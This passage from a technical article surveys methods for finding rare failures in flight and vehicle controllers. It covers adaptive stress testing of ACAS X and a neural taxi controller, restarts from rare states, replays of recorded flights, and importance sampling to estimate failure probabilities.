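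In this example, the penalty for ending without a failure has to exceed 6, because three gusts of zero earn −2.76 and the three gusts of 2 that cause a failure earn −8.76. With a penalty of only 5, a safe landing in calm air would total −7.76, and the algorithm would choose it over the failure. Using the miss distance as the penalty also helps the algorithm rank the runs that don't fail, as ρ does.

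### Choosing a search algorithm

Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree whose branches are sequences of disturbances. Each pass follows existing branches, adds a new one and finishes the run with random disturbances. The algorithm then uses the total reward to update the average score of every branch it followed. At each fork it chooses the disturbance with the highest value of:

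average score + c √(log N / n)

N is the number of visits to the fork, n is the number of times the algorithm has tried that disturbance there, and c is a constant. The second term favours disturbances with few trials. Since a gust can take infinitely many values, the algorithm needs a limit on new ones, or it would never try the same one twice. It adds a disturbance only while the fork has fewer than kN^α of them. With the settings that Lee and colleagues used (k = 0.5, α = 0.85), a fork with 100 visits has about 25 disturbances.

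Tree search suits simulators whose internal state is hidden. Lee and colleagues had only a compiled version of their collision avoidance system, so the search couldn't read or set its variables. The search chose only the seeds of the random number generator, integers that determine the random values the simulator draws next. Replaying the same seeds reproduces the failure exactly. However, the tree grows from one starting state, and its results don't carry over to similar states.

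Deep reinforcement learning can generalise between states. In deep Q-learning, a neural network takes the current state and estimates, for each disturbance on a fixed list, the total reward that will follow. Training moves each estimate toward the reward just received plus the best estimate for the next state. The resulting policy can produce a harmful disturbance from many starting states, but training it takes many more runs. The disturbances also have to come from a finite list, such as a few gust strengths combined with a few stick positions.

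Bayesian optimisation works better when each run takes a lot of computation and can be described by a few numbers. It fits a statistical model to the runs so far, and the model gives a predicted ρ and an uncertainty for each untried setting. The algorithm then runs the setting with the lowest value of prediction minus a multiple of the uncertainty. For example, if the multiple is 1, a setting with a predicted ρ of 200 feet and an uncertainty of 20 scores 180, while one with a prediction of 300 and an uncertainty of 150 scores 150. The algorithm runs the second because its uncertainty is so much larger.

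Yancosek and Baheri caution that their statistical model assumes ρ changes smoothly. This assumption is poor for a bounce, where a slight change in timing can switch the controller to another mode.

Evolutionary optimisation, which builds no such model, draws a population of settings from a normal distribution, runs them all, and keeps those with the lowest ρ. The mean and spread of the kept settings define the distribution for the next generation. The method works well when there are several separate regions of failure, but it can need thousands of runs.

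### Collision avoidance and flight planning

In their AST study, Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its developers computed its advice by optimising against a probabilistic model of encounters, so it is neither a conventional control law nor a trained neural network.

The group drew 100 two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model based on US radar data. In each encounter, the search could change how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction after a delay of 5 seconds for the first and 3 seconds for later ones. A failure was a near mid-air collision, meaning that the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

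AST found a failure in 18 of the 100 encounters, using 2,000 passes of tree search per encounter. Plain Monte Carlo simulation found none in the same computing time. In a separate test with three aircraft, AST found failures in 25 of 100 encounters.

The search steered the aircraft toward each other, so these percentages are not accident rates. When the developers drew nearly six million encounters at random from the same kind of radar-based model, a later version of ACAS X had a near mid-air collision in about 1.7 of every 10,000. The comparison with Monte Carlo still shows that AST is much better at finding rare failures in a fixed time.

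In several of the two-aircraft failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude before a pilot responded to an instruction. One aircraft was instructed to climb while it was above the other, but it was below by the time its pilot responded, so the climb took it back toward the other aircraft. Other failures depended on pilots doing things they rarely do, such as diving suddenly toward passing traffic. The radar-based model overestimated the probability of such dives in service, according to Lee and colleagues, and the simulator left out the early traffic warnings that make pilots less likely to dive this way.

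The three-aircraft test gave the most useful result for a designer. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs and the other descends. With three aircraft, each could receive contradictory messages from the other two. ACAS X then instructed all three to fly at the same vertical rate, and they closed on each other without gaining vertical separation. This fault came from the logic itself and could occur without a reckless pilot, much as the Tallinn accident came from the timing of two sensible rules. The developers already knew of the fault and were working on it.

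In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) applied AST to another conventional program, from a flight management system that GE was developing. The program turns a list of waypoints into a flight path of straight lines and arcs. They counted an arc as a failure if its stated length differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by its radius and angle. The search chose the waypoints and winds for flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles. Each method had 5,000 runs.

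| Method | Failures in 5,000 runs | Run of first failure |
|---|---|---|
| AST with tree search | 4,394 | 61 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Plain Monte Carlo | 5 | 128 |
| Routes from the navigation database | 0 | none |

The cross-entropy method repeatedly shifts its random draws toward the runs that came closest to failure. The standard practice at the time was to test routes sampled from the navigation database, and those tests exposed no failures.

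AST's much higher failure count means less than it appears to, because once AST found a failure, it kept varying it to make it more likely and more severe, and some variations differed only slightly. Many of the failures came from two identical waypoints in a row. In another failure, two waypoints were about 486 feet apart, and the program drew an arc that ran 3 nautical miles past its intended end. An engineer would probably treat hundreds of these failures as one bug. The group also reports that AST's failures were more likely than those from Monte Carlo, but its measure is a ratio of logarithms, so it doesn't show how many times more likely they were.

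### A learned taxi controller

Neither of those programs was a neural network. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, tested one that steers a simulated Cessna Caravan along a taxiway at 5 metres per second. Once a second, the network takes an image from a camera on the right wing, reduced to 128 grey pixels, and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. A simple hand-designed equation then converts these estimates into a rudder command, so only the vision part is learned.

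In 400 ordinary simulations with varied clouds, times of day and starting positions, the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds. For AST, a failure meant straying more than 10 metres from the centreline.

The disturbances were changes to the image. Searching all 128 pixels separately at every step would have been impractical, so the group reduced the choice to one number, δ, the maximum change to any pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. For each δ, a neural network verification tool called Marabou calculated the pixel changes that would shift the rudder command furthest left or right. AST then only had to choose a strength and a direction once a second. The disturbance model treated δ as normally distributed around zero, and the reported scores imply a standard deviation of 0.01.

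The simplest searches allowed only full-strength disturbances to the left or right:

| Pixel change δ | Steps to failure | Log-likelihood of the path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.027 | none found | none |
| 0.028 | 26 | −125.8 |
| 0.035 | 21 | −147.9 |
| 0.040 | 11 | −98.1 |

At 0.040, a steady push to the left drove the aircraft off the taxiway. At 0.035 a steady push failed, but the search found a sequence that turned the aircraft right first and then sharply left. With six disturbance levels, the search made the aircraft swing back and forth across the centreline until it left the taxiway. An engineer testing one image at a time couldn't have found this failure, because no single image in the sequence causes it.

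Julian and colleagues then looked for the cause. In the failing run, the aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes, where the network was much more vulnerable to disturbances. They replayed the same disturbances from different points along the taxiway, which changed where the aircraft met the dashes. The aircraft reached the edge only when it crossed between dashes, which is good evidence that crossing in a gap caused the failure.

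The likelihood scores are less reliable because they reflect only the largest pixel change and don't account for how rarely random noise would form the exact pattern that Marabou calculated. In the group's own baseline, which replaced Marabou with the worst of 5,000 random patterns for each image, the aircraft never strayed more than 5 metres at a δ of 0.035. Even if the disturbance model is correct, the best path in the table, with 11 disturbances of 4 standard deviations each, is about 10³⁸ times less likely than 11 undisturbed images.

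The search also failed to find the most likely path available to it, so in practice "the most likely failure" means the most likely one the algorithm found. The six-level search at 0.035 returned a path scoring −249.5, even though it could have used the same full-strength disturbances as the two-level search, which found a path scoring −147.9. Deep Q-learning did better with six levels, at −166.7, but worse than tree search with two or four. It also took 24 to 36 hours, compared with 1 to 6 for tree search.

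The network had only about 700 weights, based on its published layer sizes, partly because the group wanted Marabou to analyse it quickly. The drone policy in Ren and colleagues' work has over ninety times as many. AST can still treat a network of that size as a black box, but a step that relies on exact calculation inside the network becomes much harder.

### Fighter and fly-by-wire tests

The F-16 test that supplied the altitude formula is a standard benchmark for falsification, and its controller is hand-designed. Yancosek and Baheri used the test to compare their method, BEACON, with plain Bayesian and evolutionary optimisation. BEACON applies Bayesian optimisation inside a small zone for 20 runs, then uses the five best runs to place the next zone, as an evolutionary method would. If two zones bring no improvement, it searches elsewhere.

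The search varied only the starting altitude, speed and three attitude angles, and included no gusts. Yancosek and Baheri repeated each test 150 times. With 100 simulations, 89.9 percent of BEACON's runs hit the ground, compared with 77.3 percent for Bayesian optimisation. The evolutionary method reached 53.9 percent and used 6,442 simulations on average.

The benchmark is a weak test of whether a method can find rare failures. The study gives no figure for purely random starts, so failures may be common throughout the search range. Some failures are also unavoidable. The range includes starts with the nose pointing almost straight down at 900 feet and 740 feet per second. Pulling out in that distance would take about 19 g, roughly twice what an F-16 can withstand, so such a start is in the losing set and no change to the controller could prevent the failure.

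Two of the other systems in the comparison were learned: a policy that drives a simulated car out of a valley and a neural network that holds a magnet in the air. In BEACON's best result on the magnet, 87.5 percent of runs failed, with a budget of 200 simulations. The evolutionary method did slightly better, at 91.9 percent, but used 1,157 simulations. In a fuel-control test, all the methods stayed between 15 and 17 percent, and the evolutionary method needed more than 14,000 simulations. BEACON therefore seems to save simulations on some problems, but its advantage depends on the system.

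*Counter Optimization-Based Testing of Flight Envelope Protections*, presented in 2022 by Braun, Steffensen and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, brought the search closer to a real flight controller. It tests a control law designed by hand, rather than learned, for a turboprop demonstrator aircraft. The law has a load factor protection, which is meant to keep the aircraft within its structural limits however hard the pilot pulls the stick. In a detailed simulation, a deep Q-learner chooses combinations of stick movements and vertical gusts that push the load factor as high as possible.

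Earlier work at the same institute had searched for worst cases with linear models, which are much faster to optimise. But a protection that switches on near a limit is strongly nonlinear, so a linear model can miss the behaviour that matters, as linear checks missed the Hornet's falling leaf. Searching over a time-varying stick input is also hard for an ordinary optimiser, because ten seconds of stick positions at ten per second makes 100 variables. The Q-learner instead chooses one action at a time, based on the current state.

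Braun and colleagues restrict the stick movements that the algorithm may use, whereas AST scores each input by its probability. The restriction keeps bizarre inputs from crowding out ones a pilot might make. It also avoids the need for a probability model of pilots, which would be hard to build, but the result comes with no estimate of how likely it is.

If a control law passes in the true worst case, milder cases need no testing, but deep Q-learning can't guarantee that it will find the true worst case. Any high load factor it does find is still a valid result for the simulator used.

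### What a search can miss

AST found no near mid-air collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one. Tree search approaches the best path as the number of passes grows without limit, but that gives no assurance after 2,000 passes. A negative result can also apply only to the narrow conditions searched. In the taxi experiment, tree search found no failure at a δ of 0.027 but found one at 0.028, and it started from a single position near the centre of a taxiway where the spacing of the paint turned out to matter.

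A successful search can also lead engineers to overlook other failures. AST's reward does not distinguish between degrees of failure, so after finding the first one, the algorithm only tries to make the path more likely. Suppose one fault causes a crash along a single path with a probability of one in a million, and a second fault causes a crash along 50 paths, each with a probability of one in five million. The second fault is ten times as likely to cause a crash, but AST would report the first. Engineers can reduce this problem by saving every failure the search finds and grouping them by cause, as Lee and colleagues did by hand. They can also repeat the search after each repair, or exclude a known failure from the requirement and search again.

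AST's likelihood estimates depend entirely on the disturbance model. The gust example assumed independent gusts, but real gusts often persist. If each pair of gusts has a correlation of 0.5, three gusts of 2 become about 490 times as likely as one of 3.5 and two of zero, instead of 1.13 times. Lee and colleagues also assume that disturbances are independent over time, but their model allows the density to depend on the current state. A simulator could therefore represent persistent wind by including the last gust in that state. An engineer who ignores persistence may repair the failure caused by a single sharp gust and overlook a much more common one.

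If a policy keeps learning in flight, as the drone's does in Ren and colleagues' work, its weights may soon differ from the fixed set that the search tested. This difficulty did not arise in any of these experiments.

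## Starting from rare transition states and replaying flights

A search that begins every run in normal flight spends most of its budget on states the controller already handles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one landing in 1,000 bounces and that one bounce in 1,000 ends in a failure. The probability that a landing bounces and then fails is the product of the two rates:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

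An engineer who simulates whole landings needs about a million to find one failure, and the aircraft bounces in only 1,000 of them. If each run can start during a bounce, about 1,000 runs are enough. If a whole landing lasts two minutes and a bounce lasts 15 seconds, the simulated flying time per failure falls from 3.8 years to about 4 hours.

However, finding the bounces also takes simulation. Simulating 100,000 ordinary landings would produce about 100 bounces, enough to estimate the first rate roughly and to provide starting states. Restarting ten times from each, with different gusts, gives the 1,000 runs. In total, this takes about a tenth of the original million runs, but the restarts share only 100 starting states. If one bounce in 500 is of a kind that can end badly, there is an 82 percent chance that none of the 100 is of that kind.

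Multiplying the two rates also requires the saved bounces to be a fair sample. An engineer who saves only the highest bounces will see more failures per restart and overestimate the risk. Failures that happen without a bounce need separate runs.

Multi-stage sampling repeats the split several times. Suppose the robustness value falls through six levels, the last of which is failure, and one run in ten gets from each level to the next. The engineer runs 1,000 landings, saves the states of the 100 or so that reach the first level, starts 1,000 new runs from those states, and repeats this for each remaining level. After 6,000 runs, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and about 100 of the runs have ended in failure.

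### Saving and restoring a state

A saved state has to include everything that affects what happens next. For an airliner in a bounce, this includes its position, speed, attitude and rotation rates, the compression of its landing-gear struts, the positions of its control surfaces and the speed of its engines. It also includes the current gust and the state of the random number generator.

The controller's memory is easier to overlook than the aircraft's motion. At Tallinn, the A320's backup computers could keep treating the aircraft as flying for 20 seconds after a gear leg extended. An engineer who restored the aircraft's motion but reset that timer would start the computer in the wrong control law. A learned policy may have memory too. Ren and colleagues' drone policy takes its own recent actions as inputs, and some networks carry an internal state from one step to the next.

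A simple test catches most omissions from a saved state. The engineer saves the state halfway through a run, restores it and applies the same disturbances as before. If the second half of the run comes out differently, the saved state is missing something.

If the simulator hides its variables, as Lee and colleagues' did, the engineer can replay the approach from the start with the same random seeds until the bounce, then change the seeds. In the example above, 1,000 such replays would take about 33 hours of simulated flight instead of 4, still far less than 3.8 years.

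### Choosing where to start

Pilots and engineers can name many useful starting states, such as a bounce of more than five feet, a stall in a turn, or a go-around with one engine slow to respond. Writing down a rule is harder when the danger depends on several things at once. In *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) instead had people label moments of simulated highway driving as dangerous or safe, then trained a neural network to predict the labels. The system under test was a deep Q-learning driver on a three-lane road, and AST controlled the eight nearest cars. The search used the network's predictions in its reward. The same labels could also be used to select starting states, though the paper didn't do this.

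In one of two traffic set-ups, the median failing run broke a published set of safe-driving rules 21 percent of the time when the reward used only the distance to the car ahead, and 32 percent of the time with the labels. The labels therefore led the search to crashes with a longer dangerous build-up, but this doesn't show that the search found crashes sooner.

An engineer can also look for critical states without labels. Many learned policies estimate the total reward that follows each action, and a state counts as critical if the estimate for the best action is far above the average. Du and Driggs-Campbell found that this definition barely improved on the distance reward. It flags a car that has neighbours on three sides but is following at a safe distance, because every action except holding speed would cause a crash. It also misses states where the car is about to crash whatever it does,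 because the estimates for all the actions are equally low.

That second property may be an advantage for choosing starting states, because a state in which no action helps is probably in the losing set and would make a poor start. But the estimates come from the policy under test, and they are likely to be least accurate in states that were rare in its training.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a separate predictor to choose the starting states. In one of their tests, a simulated humanoid had to stay standing from a randomly drawn pose. They trained five policies for this task for about 300,000 runs each, and the median policy then fell once in 110,000 runs. At that rate, another 300,000 random runs would have about a 7 percent chance of showing no falls.

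A failure this rare gives a predictor almost no examples to learn from, so the group used the falls recorded during training, when the policy was weaker. A version that falls once in 100 runs supplies 1,100 times as many examples as the final one, and a pose that topples the weak version is often hard for the final version too. The predictor estimates the probability of failure from a pose and a stage of training. That estimate may be far too high for the finished policy, but the search uses only the ranking of poses. It draws a batch of poses from the usual distribution, runs the policy from the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeats this until the policy falls.

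With the predictor, the search needed a median of 33 runs to find a fall by the humanoid. The gain in time was smaller than the gain in runs because training the predictor took 70 minutes, but the total was still about 76 minutes, compared with 77 hours for random testing. On a simulated racing car, where the starting condition was the shape of the track, the search needed 5 runs per crash, compared with 1,000 for random testing.

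A simpler method reruns the starts that caused failures in training, most recent first. It needed a median of 10,000 runs on the humanoid. For one of the five policies, none of the old starts caused a fall, so the search had to go back to random poses. The same happened with the racing car, which had fewer than 20 usable starts. A policy can learn to handle the exact states in which it once failed and still fail in similar ones.

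The predictor also relies on the final policy failing in much the same way as its earlier versions. If the last stage of training introduces a new fault, the predictor has few or no examples of it. Multi-stage sampling doesn't need earlier versions, but it needs a graded score. Uesato and colleagues recorded only whether the humanoid fell, so they expected methods of this type to work badly.

### Working backwards from a known failure

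The last few seconds of a failing run are a good place to look for other failures. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, used this idea to find failures in a detailed simulator, starting from failures found in one that needs less compute. They tested a car with a hand-designed braking rule as it approached a pedestrian at 25 miles per hour.

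AST first finds a collision in the fast simulator. The search then restarts in the detailed simulator ten steps before the end of that run, so it needs only a short sequence of disturbances to cause a collision. When it finds one, it moves the start four steps earlier. It can already cause a collision from the previous start, so it has only four new steps to learn. If five moves in a row produce no collision, the method rejects the original failure as an artefact of the fast simulator. Most rejected runs take little computation because the method tries the shortest restarts first.

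The group tested four ways a low-compute simulator can differ from a detailed one. The table shows the number of simulation steps until the first failure.

| Simplification in the cheap simulator | Cheap steps, run first | Detailed steps, backward method | Detailed steps, direct search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps of 0.5 seconds instead of 0.1 | 25,600 | 19,760 | 44,800 |
| Values rounded to one decimal place | 57,200 | 13,320 | 46,800 |
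| Tracking filter switched off | 112,000 | 18,600 | 44,800 |
| Simple noise in place of a lidar model | 100,000 | 6,330 | 135,000 |

The backward method always needed fewer detailed steps, but it needed fewer steps in total only in the lidar case. It therefore saves time when the detailed simulator is much slower. In a trial on DriveSim, Nvidia's driving simulator, 4,060 detailed steps took 10 hours. At that pace, a direct search of 44,800 steps would take more than four days.

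Reusing the search network from the simpler simulator sometimes helped, cutting the rounding case from 13,320 steps to 2,840. In other trials the reused network never found a failure, while a fresh one did. Koren and colleagues also warn that a search that starts from the simpler simulator's failures may miss those that exist only in the detailed one. If the simpler model treats the struts as rigid, for example, the search could miss any bounce that depends on how they flex.

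The same saved states can help locate the losing set. The engineer searches for actions that prevent a failure, rather than disturbances that cause one, starting from a state near the end of the flight and then trying earlier ones. If some sequence of actions recovers the aircraft from a state, that state is outside the losing set for the wind used in the search. At Luton, such a search could have tested whether the A319 was still recoverable when the two pilots' inputs began to conflict.

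### States the aircraft can never reach

The main objection to restarts is that the aircraft may be unable to reach the restored state. Suppose an engineer specifies a bounced landing by hand, with the aircraft at 12 feet, the thrust levers still in the climb position and the ground spoilers fully extended. On the A320, the spoilers don't extend at touchdown with a thrust lever above idle, so normal operation is unlikely to produce this combination. The simulated aircraft will hit the runway hard, but the engineer will learn little about the controller from the failure.

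A search makes the problem worse, because impossible states are often extreme and score well. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, because their tool, STARLA, builds new runs by splicing old ones. It cuts two runs at states for which the policy predicts nearly the same rewards, then joins the beginning of one to the end of the other. The paper calls a run valid if every state in it is reachable from its starting state, which splicing doesn't guarantee.

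STARLA therefore replays its final runs in the simulator. If the policy departs from the spliced run, the tool replaces the simulator's state with the spliced run's and checks whether the policy then takes the expected action. If it doesn't, the tool discards the run. The group justifies the substitution by sensor noise and the similarity of the two states. In one task, 94 percent of the substituted states had a cosine distance below 0.25 from the originals. That standard is loose, because a distance of 0.25 allows an angle of 41° between the two state vectors. Cosine distance also ignores magnitude, so a state with every position and speed doubled would be at distance zero from the original. A bounce needs a stricter check, in which the run plays through from its start with no substitutions.

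The two test systems were textbook problems, a pole balanced on a cart and an underpowered car in a valley. With equal budgets, STARLA found 2,367 failures on the cart against 1,789 for random testing. About a third of the random runs failed, so the result doesn't show how well the method would find rare failures. One rule extracted from the failures is more useful. It describes a cart near the right-hand edge with the pole leaning hard to the right, where the policy can save the pole only by driving off the track. By then the run is probably lost, so an engineer would do better to restart from an earlier point, while the cart still has room.

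The safest way to avoid unreachable states is to take every starting state from a run that began normally. Multi-stage sampling does this automatically, and Uesato and colleagues got the same assurance by drawing all their starting states from the training distribution. The backward method can end with a similar check, because once it has moved the start all the way back, it has a complete failing run that began normally.

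For spins, the engineer can compute the steady motions that the aircraft's equations allow at fixed control settings and start the simulation from one of them. This guarantees that the model can sustain the spin, but a pilot may not be able to get into it from normal flight.

An aircraft can also be capable of reaching a state that its current controller never takes it to. An early version of a landing policy might regularly bounce to 12 feet, while the finished version never does. Restarts from 12 feet are still worth running, since a gust or a pilot's input might put the aircraft there. But the engineer can't estimate how often the finished version will fail by multiplying the failure rate in those restarts by the early version's bounce rate.

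### Replaying recorded flights

Recorded flights supply states that a real aircraft has reached. To replay a flight, the engineer sets the simulator to the first logged state, loads the same software and settings, and recreates the wind and any obstacles. The simulated flight should then follow the recorded path. If it does, the engineer can change the wind, the timing of a command or the position of an obstacle to look for a version that fails.

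It helps to check how well the simulation matches the recorded flight in two steps. Feeding the recorded control-surface movements into the simulator tests the aircraft model alone. Letting the controller choose the movements then tests the whole control loop. ESIB's comparison of simulated and recorded elevator movements at Tallinn was the second kind of check.

Logs often lack the detail needed to reconstruct a transition. To replay the Tallinn accident, an engineer would have to try many possible timings of the gear's rebound. A recorded human response also stops being valid when the engineer changes the flight, because a pilot who met a different gust would have moved the stick differently. Zolfagharian and colleagues point out that logs of unsafe states are hard to collect.

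Much of the published work on testing near recorded flights uses small drones. One tool, Surrealist, is designed to search near real flights for obstacle positions that bring a drone closer to a collision. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone-testing competition that used Surrealist as the baseline. The competition tested PX4 Avoidance, a vision-based obstacle-avoidance program that engineers wrote by hand rather than trained. Each tool could place up to four boxes around a planned route and run up to 200 simulations per route. A test counted as a failure if the drone came within 1.5 metres of a box.

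All six competing tools found failures on at least five of the six routes, while Surrealist found them on three. The winner, WOGAN-UAV, scored 53.69 points, and Surrealist scored 9.67. This is weak evidence against searching near real flights, because the routes were planned missions and the scoring gave no credit for staying close to a recorded flight.

The organisers ran each test five times because the same boxes could give different distances from run to run. Replays should be repeated for the same reason. If five replays of one flight spread over a metre, a half-metre gap between the log and one of them doesn't mean the model is wrong. The competition compared whole paths using dynamic time warping, which stretches one path in time to fit the other. That works for spotting near-duplicate tests, but it would hide a half-second delay in a bounce.

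The UAV Testing Competition's task changed little in 2025. Its *Competition Overview* still specifies static obstacles, although the 2024 organisers had hoped to add wind. That year's overall winner, Shrinah and Eder's *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (2025), used a simplified simulator about ten times as fast as the full one to pick out random tests that looked likely to fail. The full simulator then confirmed them.

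Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, screened tests with a neural network that predicts how close the drone will come to a box. They trained it on about 2,700 simulated flights along a single straight segment. For a new route, the method shifts and rotates the roomiest segment of the route to match the original, so the same network can screen its tests. On average, 42 percent of the chosen tests brought the drone within 1.5 metres of a box, against about 10 percent of random ones. At those rates, counting the training flights, the network finds more failures per simulation than random testing only after about 850 further tests.

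The predictions transferred poorly between some routes. Shrinah and colleagues had warned that identical surroundings don't guarantee identical behaviour, because the drone's speed, heading, controller state and preceding segments can all change the outcome. A restart that restores only the geometry can go wrong for the same reason.

### Learned recovery policies

Policies that recover an aircraft from a spin or other upset have to start in a rare state, and two 2026 studies trained such policies in simulation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario* (Sayyed, Konar and Sinha, 2026) used a model of NASA's high-angle-of-attack research version of the F-18. *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning* (Demir, Cilan and colleagues, 2026), from Turkish Aerospace, used the company's model of its Hürjet jet trainer.

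| | Sayyed and colleagues | Demir and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft model | F-18 research aircraft | Hürjet jet trainer |
| Training starts | Apparently one spin state, with varied target angles of attack | Random states across the range of upsets |
| Test starts shown | One spin | Two steep, banked climbs |
| Comparison controller | Sliding-mode controller | Classical recovery controller |
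| Reported result | Recovery with about 4,000 feet lost | Wings level in 6 and 8 seconds, against 8 and 12 |

The F-18 starts at an angle of attack of 71°, falling almost vertically and yawing at 84° per second. It spins for 30 seconds before the policy takes over, which shows that the model can sustain the motion. Sayyed and colleagues call the recovery satisfactory compared with the sliding-mode controller, a conventional nonlinear design, but give no altitude loss or recovery time for it. They also say that the policy generalises to new upsets, but report no recoveries from them.

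The policy receives the exact angle of attack and sideslip as inputs. A fleet Hornet can't measure either in such a spin, so the policy would need an estimator like the one in version 10.7. A fairer simulation would give the policy estimates with realistic errors.

Demir and colleagues ended a training run whenever the load fell below −2 g. The policy learned to stay inverted until the nose came down and then roll upright, which avoids pushing the pilot up against the straps. In both published examples, it reached level flight within about 10 seconds, while the classical controller never fully levelled out. Company experts also judged it faster across the range of upsets, but Demir and colleagues don't report how many starting conditions they tested or how often either controller failed. The policy moves only the elevator and ailerons, so it can't apply opposite rudder, which is part of the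 standard spin recovery. Neither example is a spin.

Neither study reports a failure count from a random sample of starting states, or a search for starting states and gusts that make the policy fail. Larger tests are practical, since Demir and colleagues cite an earlier recovery policy for a NASA transport model that was tested about 100,000 times. The examples show that each policy can recover its simulated aircraft from a few states, but not how often it fails.

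## Estimates of failure probability and proofs of safety

An engineer can run a controller many times to estimate its failure probability, or prove that it cannot fail under stated conditions.

### What clean runs are worth

The simplest estimate comes from plain sampling, in which every run uses disturbances drawn from the disturbance model. If the true failure probability is p, the chance that n independent runs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives an upper limit on p:

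(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After n clean runs, the engineer can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that p is below about 3/n. Showing that p is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs, or 11 years of simulated flight if each landing lasts two minutes. If one of the 3 million runs fails, the limit rises to about 1.6 in a million. The same rule gives the limit of nearly 5 percent for the Hornet's 63 clean tailslides.

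The rule assumes that every run tests the same version of the controller, so the count starts again from zero after retraining. Results from runs restarted from saved bounces need a correction for how rarely bounces happen.

Measuring a small probability takes many more runs than bounding it. For plain sampling, the standard error (the typical size of an estimate's random error) is about 1/√(np) of the true value, where n is the number of runs and p is the probability of failure. Reducing it to 10 percent of the true value takes about 100 failures, which means 100 million runs if one run in a million fails.

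### Sampling where the failures are

Nearly all of those 100 million runs are uneventful. Importance sampling avoids most of them by drawing disturbances from a different distribution, q(x), in which failures are common, and then correcting for the change:

p_fail ≈ (1/n) × Σ f(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it doesn't, and p(x) is the disturbance model. The ratio p/q is the run's weight, so if q makes a disturbance a thousand times more common than p does, each resulting failure counts as a thousandth of a failure.

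Suppose a landing fails whenever a single gust exceeds 4.75, where gusts follow a standard normal distribution. The probability of this is about one in a million. The engineer instead draws gusts from a normal distribution centred on 4.75, so about half the runs fail. The weight of each is:

p(x) / q(x) = e^(11.28 − 4.75x)

A gust of 5 has a weight of 3.8 × 10⁻⁶, and a gust of 6 has a weight of 3.3 × 10⁻⁸. Gusts below 4.75 cause no failure, so they add zero to the average. The average over all the draws approaches one in a million, and about 540 runs are enough for a standard error of 10 percent.

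The method can also miss a type of failure and greatly underestimate the total probability. Suppose a gust from the opposite direction also makes the landing fail when it goes below −4.5. This has a probability of 3.4 in a million, higher than that of the first failure, so the true total is about 4.4 in a million. But gusts drawn around 4.75 fall below −4.5 only about once in 10²⁰ draws, so the 540 runs will almost certainly contain none. The estimate will still be about one in a million, and its calculated standard error will still be about 10 percent because it comes from the same draws.

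The formula is still technically correct, because it requires only that q be above zero wherever a failure is possible, and a normal distribution is above zero everywhere. A sampled gust of −4.5 would have a weight of about 150 trillion, and over an enormous number of repetitions such rare weights would bring the average up to the right value. In practice, the engineer gets an estimate that is too low, with a small error bar.

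Drawing half the gusts around 4.75 and half around −4.5 would solve the problem, but only for an engineer who already knows about the second failure. Plain sampling is a useful check because, in 3 million runs, the engineer would expect about 3 failures from the estimate but see about 13.

### Learning where to sample

A real controller has no known threshold to centre the gusts on, so a search has to find the failures first. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, used AST for this at NASA's Ames Research Center. They trained a failure policy, a network that gives the disturbance most likely to lead to a failure from each state. They then resampled by running the simulator again, drawing most disturbances from around the policy's choices and 5 percent from the ordinary model, and weighted the results.

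The test case was a small aircraft drifting toward a runway in gusts, with no controller correcting its path. A run counted as a failure if the aircraft arrived too far from the centreline. The exact failure probability is 4.02 × 10⁻¹³, so plain sampling would need an average of about 2.5 trillion runs to find one failure. After 25,000 training runs and 10 million weighted runs, the estimate was 3.25 × 10⁻¹³, which is 19 percent too low. Its standard error was 42 percent of the estimate, so zero was within three standard errors.

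Long runs make the weights unstable. The 5 percent share of ordinary disturbances keeps the weight of each time step below 20, but a run's weight is the product of the weights of all its steps. Over ten steps, that product can approach 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, so a few heavily weighted runs can dominate the average.

Lipkis and Agogino also warn that a partly trained failure policy consistently gives estimates that are too low, which makes the controller look safer than it is. They suggest also computing an upper limit from plain runs. One formula they offer, a Chernoff bound, would need about 6 trillion runs without a failure to support a limit of one in a million, so the 3/n rule is much better.

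*Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2025) replaced the weights with a Markov chain, a sequence in which each run is a random variation of the one before. The chain starts from a likely failure found by AST. At each step, the computer changes the disturbances at random and simulates the new run. If the new run doesn't fail, the chain keeps the old one. If it fails and is more likely than the old run, the chain moves to it. If it fails but is less likely, the chain moves to it with a probability equal to its likelihood divided by the old run's. Over time, the chain visits failing runs in the proportions in which the disturbance model would produce them.

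These runs show what a typical failure looks like. They can't show how rare failures are, because the chain contains no safe runs for comparison. To get a probability, Lipkis and Agogino run further chains on a softened version of the problem:

p(x) × e^(β d(x) / ln θ)

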